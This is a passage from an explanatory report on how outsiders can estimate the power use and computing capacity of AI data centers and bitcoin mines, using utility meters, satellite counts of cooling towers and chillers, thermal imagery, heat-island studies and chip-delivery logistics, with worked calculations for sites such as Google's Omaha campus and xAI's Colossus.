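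The 403 sites therefore used between 1.5% and 2.2% of US electricity from May 2024 to April 2025, with a central estimate of 1.8%. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale sites account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites.

The range of 68 to 99 TWh comes entirely from uncertainty about how much of their capacity the sites were using. It doesn't account for errors in the capacity figures or for the 272 sites that the team couldn't confirm. Comparison with International Energy Agency figures suggests that the sample covers 56% to 82% of the electricity that US hyperscale sites use. The emissions are even less certain because they also depend on which power plants supply each site. The preprint gave 37 to 54 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, while the published study gives 21 to 31 million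 for the same electricity totals.

The totals are also out of date because Colossus 2 opened after the study period ended. Epoch AI's figures imply a capacity of about 1,230 MW for Colossus 2 in June 2026. At a load factor of 0.70, it would use 7.5 TWh a year, equal to 9% of the central estimate for all 403 sites.

### What a meter adds

A meter measures electricity use directly, so there is no need to assume a load factor. The median site in the study has a capacity of 36 MW and would use between 151 and 221 million kWh a year under the four assumptions. A year of electricity bills would show the actual figure. An hourly record is more useful because it can also show the nearly flat load typical of a computing site. The load is never perfectly flat. Guidi and colleagues point out that even if the servers drew constant power, the cooling would need more on hot or humid days.

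Over shorter periods the load can vary sharply. Owen writes that xAI planned to run Colossus off the grid, but that the data center's load was damaging the gas turbines. The account is secondhand but plausible, since thousands of chips training one model tend to compute and pause together, so their power draw can jump within seconds. An hourly reading averages out those jumps. Large batteries also absorb them, and The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* describes a very large battery system at the Memphis operation.

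A utility's meter measures only the power that the utility supplies. While Colossus 2 was running on turbines in Southaven, that power never passed through the Memphis grid, so the grid meter could have read close to zero even though the site was one of the largest data centers in the world. To measure the turbines' output, an investigator would have needed the plant's own records or the gas supplier's meter. A site with its own power plant has more equipment visible from above, but the utility can measure less of its power use.

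The opposite is now happening at Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Musk announced on November 29, 2026 that the site was being connected to the regional grid at 500 kilovolts for almost 1 GW of extra power. The voltage is consistent with that claim. At 500 kilovolts, 1 GW requires about 1,150 amperes in each of a line's three conductors. At 100 kilovolts it would require more than 5,700, and so far thicker wires or more of them. But a high-voltage line, like a substation, shows only the power a site could draw. If the turbines stay in Southaven as backup, they will look the same in a photograph whether or not they are running.

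The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that runs the regional grid, has not said how many megawatts the connection will carry, though it will know the actual figure from its meters. MLGW was unusually open in publishing xAI's contracted supply, but that figure doesn't show how much xAI used from hour to hour. Aldern notes that data center operators are reluctant to disclose such data, and utilities generally treat a customer's readings as confidential. A regulator or a court can often demand the readings, but a journalist or a foreign government usually has no access to them.

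### The same megawatts for a different user

Even perfect readings would not show what the chips were computing. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, which Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) puts at over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using them by June 1. Its entries for the site list 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents both before and after that date, although a different company was now running different models on the machines.

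The change was large commercially, but the meter would have recorded at most a dip in power use while one company moved out and the other moved in. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to link the site to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, and was charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. At that price, a year's rent would exceed the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost.

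Very detailed power readings might indicate the type of work the chips are doing. Training a model can keep them equally busy all night, while customer demand tends to fall when customers are asleep. But a company can fill the quiet hours with training, and a utility can't tell one model from another by its power use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. Governments would monitor power consumption to help find AI chips, and would also use supply-chain records, inspections and whistleblowers. But inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check what they were doing.

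## Cooling equipment: Google's data center in Omaha

The Memphis utility published how much power it had agreed to supply to a data center, but few utilities do. Elsewhere, outsiders often have to estimate the power from the cooling equipment. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the group looks at cooling first because it is a useful clue to power, which in turn gives an idea of a site's computing capacity and cost. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good place to test the method because a permit document gives the size of the cooling towers.

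### Towers, chillers and dry coolers

A cooling tower sprays warm water over a honeycomb-like material while a large fan pulls air through the material. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. The tower often works with a water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine that usually stands indoors, where satellites can't see it.

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that stands on the roof or beside the building and blows its heat straight into the air. A dry cooler has no refrigeration, only fans that blow outside air over a coil with water flowing through it. No water evaporates, but the water can't get colder than the air.

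| Equipment | Appearance from above | Heat that a large unit can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Blocks in rows or clusters, with wide round fans | 7–8 MW per fan, sometimes much more |
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | Up to 2 MW with 18 fans |
| Dry cooler | Much like an air-cooled chiller | Up to 2 MW with more than 20 fans |

The capacities come from *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a guide to data center cooling from the research company SemiAnalysis. In an image with 30 cm pixels, a tower fan 5.5 meters wide is about 18 pixels across, which is enough to count and measure it. A chiller fan is typically a little under a meter wide, so it is only about three pixels across and can blur into its neighbors. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI could make out 24 fans on each rectangular unit in a row and concluded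 that the units were air-cooled chillers.

The Federation of American Scientists found both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 in Memphis, so an analyst had to count each type separately. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers are worth their cost only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a group of them beside a small building suggests that something inside gives off an unusual amount of heat.

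### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for features that predict how much heat a unit can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans is a good predictor. Cooling towers have their own model, and the features that go into the models include the diameter of the fans and the floor space that a unit takes up. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, measures the fans, and gets a capacity for each unit. The rest is arithmetic:

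Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is more than 1 because power supplies and lights also warm the building, so the cooling equipment has to remove more heat than the servers produce. It is less than the peak PUE because some of the facility's electricity drives equipment outdoors, where the heat doesn't have to be removed.

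Peak PUE depends partly on the type of cooling. The large air-cooled chiller that Ontiveros and colleagues use as an example needs 500 kW of electricity to remove 2 MW of heat, a ratio of one to four, when the outside air is at 35°C. A water-cooled chiller needs only about a seventh of the heat it removes, plus some power for its pumps and tower fans. Misidentifying the equipment can therefore distort the estimate of facility power through both the cooling capacity and the peak PUE.

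Measurement adds a smaller error. If an analyst mismeasures the diameter of a 5.5-meter fan by one 30 cm pixel, the calculated area is off by about 11%. Averaging measurements of several identical fans reduces this error.

### Seven towers and a permit

One of Epoch AI's images shows a building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

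Cooling towers appear in air quality permits because the droplets that escape from them carry minerals, which become fine dust when the water dries. The permit document for Omaha gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute equals one cooling tower ton, and one cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts:

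144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit gives a flow of water, which has to be converted to heat. The convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. The same flow would carry 169 MW if the water cooled by 8°F, and 254 MW if it cooled by 12°F. The permit is good evidence that the model correctly estimated the size of the equipment, but the agreement to within 1% also depends on a round number that engineers use for convenience.

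A refrigeration ton, the usual measure for chillers, is 3,517 watts. A cooling tower ton is a quarter larger, to allow for the heat that a chiller's compressor adds to the water. Using refrigeration tons by mistake would give 169 MW.

### Why the building has so much cooling

Epoch AI assumes by default that Google's peak PUE is 1.2, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. With an overhead of 1.1, the seven towers could support about 191 MW of IT power. But *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's page on the site, lists only 79 MW for each building and 237 MW for the three in operation. The towers' cooling capacity is 2.7 times the IT power of one building, far more than the overhead can explain.

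Spare equipment probably accounts for part of the difference, since operators install more cooling than they need in case a unit fails. Even with two of the seven towers in reserve, the other five could remove about 150 MW.

Google's cooling design may explain more. Ontiveros and colleagues describe how water goes directly to the towers, bypassing the chillers, whenever the weather allows. Some Google data centers have no chillers at all. Towers that work without a chiller must be larger to remove the same amount of heat, because they have to make the water cold enough on their own, even on humid days, when less water evaporates. Google may also have included spare cooling capacity for hotter chips.

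At another Google campus, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 28 tower fans for about 200 MW of IT power, or roughly 7 MW per fan. At that rate, the 14 fans in Omaha would serve about 100 MW:

| Method | Power or heat for one Omaha building |
|---|---|
| Cooling capacity, from the model | 210.5 MW |
| Cooling capacity, from the permit's water flow | 211.7 MW |
| IT power, with a cooling overhead of 1.1 | 191 MW |
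| IT power, at 7 MW per fan | 100 MW |
| IT power that Epoch AI lists | 79 MW |

The last two figures are reasonably close, which suggests that Google's towers often have much more capacity than the servers need. So the close match with the permit doesn't show that the IT power estimate is right. An analyst could get the cooling capacity exactly right and still overstate the IT power by a factor of two.

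Counting towers too early causes the opposite error, an underestimate of cooling capacity. Omaha's second building had three towers in July 2024, and workers were still finishing its towers that November. At the third building, the towers stood unusually far apart in May 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign that Google would fill the gaps before opening the building, but towers added later would raise the cooling capacity.

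### Cooling capacity and current use

Even a correct figure for IT power shows only how much power the equipment could use, rather than how much it is using. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count fans but can't determine their speed. The colored ghosts at Horinger, for example, showed only that fans were turning.

Ontiveros and colleagues explain that the power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed moves half as much air with an eighth of the power. Operators therefore have a good reason to run many fans slowly, and every fan may be turning even at a quiet site.

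Water records would say more about use. Google's data centers consume more than one liter of water for each kilowatt-hour, by the same guide's figures. If the three Omaha buildings averaged 60% of their capacity, they would consume at least:

237,000 kW × 0.6 × 8,760 hours × 1 liter per kWh ≈ 1.2 billion liters a year

A water meter that recorded half as much would suggest that the servers were working less than that. The comparison is rough because towers evaporate more water in hot weather and Google's average may not apply to Nebraska. Water utilities, like electric utilities, usually own the meters and don't publish a customer's readings.

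### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to computing, Epoch AI needs to know which chips are inside. It then divides the IT power by the power that each chip takes, including its share of the rest of the server and the other IT equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

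A 79 MW building would hold about 38,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at 2.09 kW each including overheads. That is equivalent to about 95,000 H100s. The same building filled with H100s would hold about 54,000.

Google mostly uses chips of its own design, called TPUs, and no image shows which generation is in a building. As at Horinger, Epoch AI infers the type from the date, here using its records of what Google was acquiring and allowing a quarter of a year between sale and operation. The list for Omaha runs from the TPU v5e to the newer TPU v7. Epoch AI's timeline for the site shows how much this step matters:

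| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

All five buildings have the same estimated IT power, but the last is supposed to do ten times as much computing as the first. The figures for Buildings 4 and 5 are especially uncertain, because in May 2026 their sites were still empty, cleared land.

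Because the choice of chip depends on the date, an error in a building's opening date also causes an error in its estimated computing. Estimated computing per unit of power rose 2.3-fold in the 19 months between Buildings 2 and 3, or about 4% a month. An analyst who dated Building 3 six months too early would understate its computing by more than a fifth, even with a perfect count of its towers.

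The inference also assumes that Google keeps the same chips. If it replaced those in Building 1 with its latest ones, the site's computing power could rise considerably with no change to the towers. The towers also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI warns that a unit's true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on the conditions in which the operator runs it. The errors found so far have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that value.

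These comparisons are encouraging but probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data, and a model nearly always fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new data. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so the model could match them because both are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Omaha building, that means a range of about 56 to 111 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside it. Adding up the three buildings probably doesn't reduce the percentage error much. They have the same owner and similar equipment, so if the model overestimates one, it is likely to overestimate all of them.

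Analysts have more evidence about Abilene. Epoch AI's six estimates for each building range from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports and others from the cooling and the chips. Epoch AI compared them and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than taking an average, which could have given the weakest sources as much influence as the strongest. The highest estimate is 29% above 147 MW and the lowest only 5% below. Images also show the site's substations and gas turbines, so analysts have a fair chance of catching an error in one kind of evidence by checking it against another.

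Epoch AI made a much worse error with Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. It mistook the equipment there for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which cool refrigerant with outside air and evaporate no water.

The mistake could be so large because the tower has more cooling capacity than a chiller for the same area of fan. Each fan in Omaha has an area of about 24 square meters and a capacity of 15 MW, or 0.63 MW per square meter. If the fans on an 18-fan chiller are 0.9 meters wide, the chiller removes about 0.17 MW per square meter, between a quarter and a third as much.

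Epoch AI noticed the Fairwater mistake because the answer was absurd. If the wrong model had given a figure only 50% too high, it might have looked reasonable. Good images and drone pictures from the side help, but the most useful check is a second source that doesn't depend on recognizing the equipment, such as engineers' permits or chip numbers.

### Data centers with no visible fans

The method fails if there is no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says the building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings.

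Ontiveros and colleagues describe an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, whose largest building has 50 MW of IT power and no visible chillers, dry coolers or towers. They believe the building draws in outside air through slatted openings in its walls and blows it out through the roof. A 48 MW Microsoft design works this way. It filters the outside air, moistens it on hot days to cool it, and passes it through the servers once.

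Such a building still has to move an enormous amount of air. The guide's rule of thumb is at least 165 cubic feet per minute for each kilowatt of heat:

50,000 kW × 165 ≈ 8.3 million cubic feet per minute, or about 3,900 cubic meters per second

That airflow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in less than a second. The openings must be large, and an aircraft or drone could photograph them from the side. But nobody has published a tested way to estimate power from their size, and a satellite image taken from directly overhead might show only a roof with some vents.

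Other cooling designs have even less equipment to count. One of Google's data centers in Finland uses seawater for cooling, and some European operators send part of their waste heat to nearby homes. An outsider who applied the tower model to the Finnish site would find no towers and might conclude that it used little power.

Epoch AI expects cooling without visible equipment to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Nvidia's large GB200 racks take about 120 kW each and need liquid cooling, while a typical rack in a modern cloud data center previously took 15 to 20 kW, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Meta abandoned several half-built data centers with an older, air-cooled design and switched to a design better suited to AI. The newest AI sites should therefore be easier to measure than older ones, though an organization that didn't need the newest chips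 could still use an Amazon-style building.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that power consumption, chip types and chip numbers are hard to determine from satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists cites their argument. The results from Omaha and elsewhere counter part of this argument.

A power estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one and to follow a site as it grows. It doesn't show how much power the site is using, since the fans look the same at any speed. Satellites can partly fill this gap at sites that generate their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how a NASA satellite instrument detected the rise in pollution as the turbines for Colossus 2 came into use. That method wouldn't work for a site like Omaha,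 which gets its power from the grid.

Nothing in the cooling equipment contradicts Heim and Pilz on the type of chip. Epoch AI infers the type from dates, sales and ownership, and only the dates come from images. This method works fairly well for Google, which buys in large quantities and mostly uses its own chips. It would work badly for a company that kept its purchases secret, or for a building where several tenants had installed different machines.

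The estimated number of chips depends on the estimates of both power and chip type, so errors in either affect it. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 and the analyst confuses H100s with B200s, which differ by a factor of 1.75 in computing per megawatt, the estimate of computing could be off by a factor of about 2.5. Such an estimate is still useful for ranking the world's largest sites, which differ by much more, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a strict limit on the number of chips at one site.

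Heim and Pilz's argument is strongest when the operator has something to hide. Scher and Thiergart accept that cooling equipment might distinguish AI data centers from others, but think a government could disguise the difference fairly easily. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise warn that concealment can suppress the signs that analysts look for in satellite images, but do not estimate how much concealment it would take. Google, by contrast, put its towers in the open and described them in a permit. Epoch AI's reported errors come from companies that mostly had no reason to mislead anyone counting their fans, so the errors would probably be larger at a site whose owner had such a reason.

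## Waste heat: the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas

Counting a data center's fans gives its cooling capacity, while a thermal image can help show which parts of the site are running at a given moment. SatVu, which operates the HotSat satellites, has published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

### An earlier business run by machines

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers called miners keep its ledger by guessing numbers until one number meets a set condition. The owner of the winning computer adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and receives new bitcoins. The only way to win more often is to guess faster, so a mine is a building full of chips that repeat one calculation trillions of times a second. It needs a lot of power and cooling but only a small staff, and it ships no goods. A mine is a useful precedent for a business in which machines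 do nearly all the work, though it isn't an AI-run organization, because people still decide when to buy machines and where to put them.

These businesses can be very large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the US Energy Information Administration, which identified 137 mining sites in the country with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Individual sites reached 500 MW. Pixel Envy's *The Environmental Burden of the United States’ Bitcoin Mining Boom* quotes an earlier study by Guidi and colleagues, who found that the 34 largest US mines used 32.3 TWh in the year from mid-2022, a third more than Los Angeles:

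32.3 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 34 mines ≈ 108 MW per mine

By the same team's later central estimate, the average hyperscale data center draws about 23 MW.

### One image from 2023

SatVu (2025) released the Rockdale image on December 16, 2025. The company said rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm, while other parts of the site were dormant. It did not name the mine's owner, say when the image was taken or give the site's power use.

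Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, that satellite worked only from June to December 2023, so the image was at least about two years old when SatVu described it as showing "near-real-time activity".

The mine probably belongs to Riot Platforms. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says it does and puts the site's consumption at 700 MW. Earthjustice's *The Impacts of Cryptomining* lists a second mine in Rockdale, Bitdeer's, but at 170 MW it is a poorer match for SatVu's description of one of the largest in the country. Earthjustice also puts Riot's mine at 450 MW in April 2023, so the 700 MW may describe a later stage of construction. If so, some of the dormant areas might have been unfinished. They could also have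 been shut down for repairs or because power was expensive that day. The image doesn't show which.

### What SatVu sells

SatVu's customers for such images include investors who want to learn that a data center has started up before its owner announces it. Thomas Cobti, a SatVu vice president, told Payload that thermal images show roughly what is happening underneath a structure. The camera records only the temperature of outer surfaces, so any activity inside has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable for a transformer, which warms up when current flows through it, but much weaker for servers under an insulated roof.

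SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales article published in January, went further and promised round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". But clouds block thermal infrared, and SatVu had no working satellite at the time because HotSat-1 had failed and HotSat-2 had not yet launched.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented HotSat-2's first images on May 7, showing two oil refineries and a gas plant. The satellite had imaged one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Investors want this kind of early notice about data centers. SatVu also said the gas plant, in Australia, was running at 50% of capacity, but did not explain how it got the figure or compare it with the operator's records.

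SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 began commercial service on June 29, and WMO listed the satellite as operational two days later. By December 7, a third satellite had returned its first images, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu eventually wants enough satellites for 20 visits a day.

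Independent assessments are scarce. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the European Commission accepted SatVu as a data supplier in June 2025, according to ESA's *UK-based thermal imaging specialist joins Copernicus* (2025). Their acceptance endorses the company but doesn't test whether its images can measure a data center's activity.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Satellites that measure the true temperature of the sea compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 can't make that correction. This matters less when comparing two chillers in the same image, which are seen through nearly the same air, than when comparing the same site in July and January.

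### Why temperature doesn't give megawatts

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The total rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so near 300 kelvin (27°C) each additional degree adds about 6 watts per square meter:

4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300³ ≈ 6.1 W per square meter per degree

This is very little compared with the heat from a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW computing site fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. If its roof were 5°C warmer than it would be with the servers off, the extra radiation would be:

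2,000 × 6.1 × 5 ≈ 61 kW, or 0.6% of 10 MW

To radiate all 10 MW, the roof would have to be about 280°C, so almost all the heat must leave as warm air or water vapor.

Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths that thermal cameras use, so a satellite mostly measures the metal of the cooling equipment and not the air blowing out of it. Even an exact air temperature would not be enough, because the heat also depends on the airflow. A cubic meter of air carries away about 1,200 joules for each degree that it warms:

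830 cubic meters per second × 1,200 × 10°C ≈ 10 MW

1,660 cubic meters per second × 1,200 × 5°C ≈ 10 MW

The second site has cooler exhaust but gives off just as much heat. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports exhaust between 8 and 14°C warmer than the surrounding air at air-cooled sites. An analyst who knew the airflow but had to guess the temperature within that range could misjudge the heat output by a factor of up to 1.75.

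Thermal images are therefore much better at showing which units are running than at showing how heavily they are loaded. If six chillers in a row of ten identical ones are warm, the other four are probably off. In that case the row is removing heat at no more than 60% of its capacity, and at less if any of the six are running at part load.

### A 10 MW site in a 100-meter pixel

In a coarse image, even the difference between on and off can disappear. A 10 MW site might have six large air-cooled chillers, each covering 30 square meters, for a total of 180 square meters. Suppose that their surfaces are 10°C warmer than the ground around them. If they all fall in one 100-meter Landsat pixel, their warmth is averaged over 10,000 square meters:

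180 ÷ 10,000 × 10°C = 0.18°C

The sun has a much larger effect. If it makes the 2,000-square-meter roof 20°C warmer than nearby grass, the roof raises the same pixel's average by 4°C, even with every server switched off.

| Pixel width | Effect of the six chillers | Effect of the sunlit roof |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | About 10°C in some 15 pixels | 20°C in some 160 pixels |
| 100 m (Landsat) | 0.18°C in one pixel | 4°C in one pixel |
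| 500 m (MODIS, a NASA instrument) | 0.007°C in one pixel | 0.16°C in one pixel |

In an image with 3.5 m pixels, the chillers form a distinct warm patch, although a single unit is narrower than a pixel and would blur a little at the edges. In the Landsat image, they raise the temperature by less than the usual difference between a damp field and a dry one. A 450 MW mine might have 45 times as much cooling equipment, so it should be noticeable even in a Landsat image, but the image would not show which buildings were running.

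Friedland (2025), in a University of Wisconsin poster, examined a large data center in Atlanta in Landsat images from the first five months of 2022. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings. Friedland interprets this as a sign of excess heat from the facility, but a large warehouse in the sun might have looked much the same. The poster gives no power figures for comparison and leaves changes over time to future work.

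### Sun, wind and water

HotSat-2 makes its second pass at midnight, when much of the sun's heat is gone, though concrete and asphalt can stay warm for hours. Night images also avoid reflected sunlight, which contains some mid-wave infrared and can make a bright roof seem warmer than it is.

Wind cools surfaces, so a chiller doing the same work looks cooler on a breezy night. Bare, shiny metal also radiates much less than painted metal at the same temperature, so a camera that isn't corrected for this will underestimate the bare metal's temperature.

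The type of cooling can change the reading even more. An air-cooled chiller has to be warmer than the air to get rid of its heat. A cooling tower relies mostly on evaporation, and evaporating about 4 liters of water a second is enough to carry away 10 MW, so on a hot day the tower may be barely warmer than its surroundings. In a thermal image, a row of towers like Google's in Omaha could look cooler than a much smaller air-cooled mine.

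Warm water is easier to detect if it stays at the surface. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outlet. The plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at one point on the surface, so a data center that used seawater would normally leave a much fainter trace.

Gas turbines are at the other extreme, with exhaust hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. This is why a drone with a thermal camera could pick out the running turbines at xAI's Southaven site.

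### Shutdowns as a natural test

Bitcoin mines could provide the needed test of thermal images. A mine loses only its earnings while it is off, so it can shut down whenever electricity costs more than the bitcoins it would mine are worth. Earthjustice says Texas miners make millions by selling power back to the grid at peak times. During a winter storm in December 2022, North American miners switched off so many machines that the bitcoin network lost more than a third of its computing power.

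An analyst could take thermal images of the same mine on nights when it was running at full power, at half power and not at all, and compare the temperatures with readings from the mine's electricity meter. If the chillers' temperature followed the load closely, thermal images could give at least a rough measure of power use at sites with the same equipment. If the chillers looked the same at half and full power, the images could show only whether the mine was running.

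Neither SatVu nor any independent group appears to have published such a comparison for Rockdale or any other computing site. It would be hard to arrange, because Texas power is usually most expensive in the late afternoon and early evening, while HotSat-2 passes around noon and midnight. A winter storm may keep the mining machines off all night, but it also brings clouds. The 2023 image could serve as a test only if SatVu published the time it was taken, so that someone could match it with the mine's power records.

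### Two degrees of warming, or a hot roof

A data center's heat could also reveal it indirectly, by warming the land around it. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, reported a very large effect of this kind. They matched satellite measurements of surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-meter squares, with the locations of data centers outside dense cities. After removing seasonal changes, they found that the surface was on average 2.07°C warmer in the month a data center opened than over the previous five years. The increase at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. An average warming of 1°C extended 4.5 km from the sites, and some warming reached 10 km.

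The study did not compare the sites with other new buildings, so it does not show whether computing caused the warming. If computing did cause it, anyone could look for data centers in free, coarse satellite data. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, argues that the study mostly measured the effect of replacing grass with roofs and parking lots. If these are 20°C warmer than grass, 25,000 square meters of them would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter square by 2°C, whatever the building was for. Fortune (2026) reports that some independent researchers raised the same objection.

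Masley also shows that there isn't enough waste heat. An outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree that it warms, partly by radiation and partly to the air. Keeping a circle with a radius of 4.5 km warmer by 1°C would therefore take at least:

64 million square meters × 10 W ≈ 640 MW

All of that heat would have to go into the ground, but most of it rises or blows away. The average US hyperscale site in Guidi and colleagues' study has a capacity of only 40 MW, which could warm the circle by 0.06°C at most. This is a strong argument against waste heat as the main cause, because it doesn't depend on knowing what else changed near the sites.

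The timing is harder to explain, because the warming appears suddenly in the month of opening, although builders clear the land and put up the roof well before that. It is also nearly the same whether Marinoni and colleagues compare that month with the previous year (2.03°C) or the previous ten years (2.12°C). If construction were the cause, much of the warming should already have happened by the final year, so the first figure should be clearly smaller. Masley concedes that the jump is a mystery and suggests that the recorded opening dates may be unreliable, but random errors in the dates would make the warming look more gradual. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since companies usually fill a data center with servers over many months. The jump may come from the way the team processed the data, but nobody has shown how.

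Measurements on the ground showed a smaller effect. Between June and October 2025, the Arizona State University team, led by David Sailor, drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix. The team used several cars at once to measure the air upwind and downwind of a site at the same time, which rules out most effects of weather and time of day. The downwind air was warmer by 0.7 to 0.9°C on average and 2.2°C at most, and the difference was detectable up to about half a kilometer away.

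These figures are physically plausible. In a wind of 3 meters per second, 169 MW of heat spread through a stream of air 500 meters wide and 100 meters high would warm the air by about 0.9°C. The width and height are guesses, but reasonable ones. Some of the measured warming could still come from the sites' roofs and pavement, which also heat the air.

The Phoenix study measured the temperature of the air and the satellite study measured that of the ground, so both sets of measurements could be right. For an outsider looking for hidden computing, the Phoenix result is the more reliable guide. It implies that someone would have to be within a few blocks of a data center to detect its heat in the air, and at that distance the building would be easier to spot.

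### Mining or AI

A thermal image can't show whether a site's chips were mining bitcoin or running AI models, and electricity records often can't either, because both kinds of site draw nearly constant power. In its release, SatVu called the Rockdale mine a data center and discussed it alongside the growth of AI.

Other evidence can sometimes distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center. A site that repeatedly shuts down when power prices jump is more likely to be a mine, because an AI company usually has customers waiting or expensive chips that it wants to keep busy. A mine also has less need for backup generators, so a large site with none visible in an ordinary satellite image may be a mine. Neither sign is conclusive, because an AI company can agree to cut its power use at peak times, and a mine's owner can replace the mining machines with AI servers while keeping the building and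 its grid connection.

Bitcoin's public ledger provides a check on mining activity that has no equivalent for AI computing. The rate at which miners add to the ledger shows roughly how much computing they are doing worldwide, so when a storm shuts down the mines in Texas, anyone can see the total fall without using a satellite.

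## Hardware deliveries: what the chip-smuggling cases show

AI chips have to reach a building before they can run there, which gives outsiders something to look for even though AI computing has no public ledger like bitcoin's. A truck carrying servers is big enough to photograph, but its cargo is hidden and it may leave within an hour. US prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling AI chips to China, and the evidence they have published comes mostly from paperwork, payments and messages.

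### A hundred thousand chips by truck

Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, according to Epoch AI. It weighs about 1.36 metric tons, and a large US truck can carry about 20. With 300 kg of packing for each rack, a truck could take 12 of them:

100,000 chips ÷ 72 ≈ 1,389 racks

1,389 racks × 1.36 ≈ 1,900 metric tons

1,389 racks ÷ 12 ≈ 116 truckloads

Network equipment and storage would require more truckloads. Epoch AI estimates that a B300, one of Nvidia's current chips, costs roughly $40,000, so each truck would carry about $35 million in chips.

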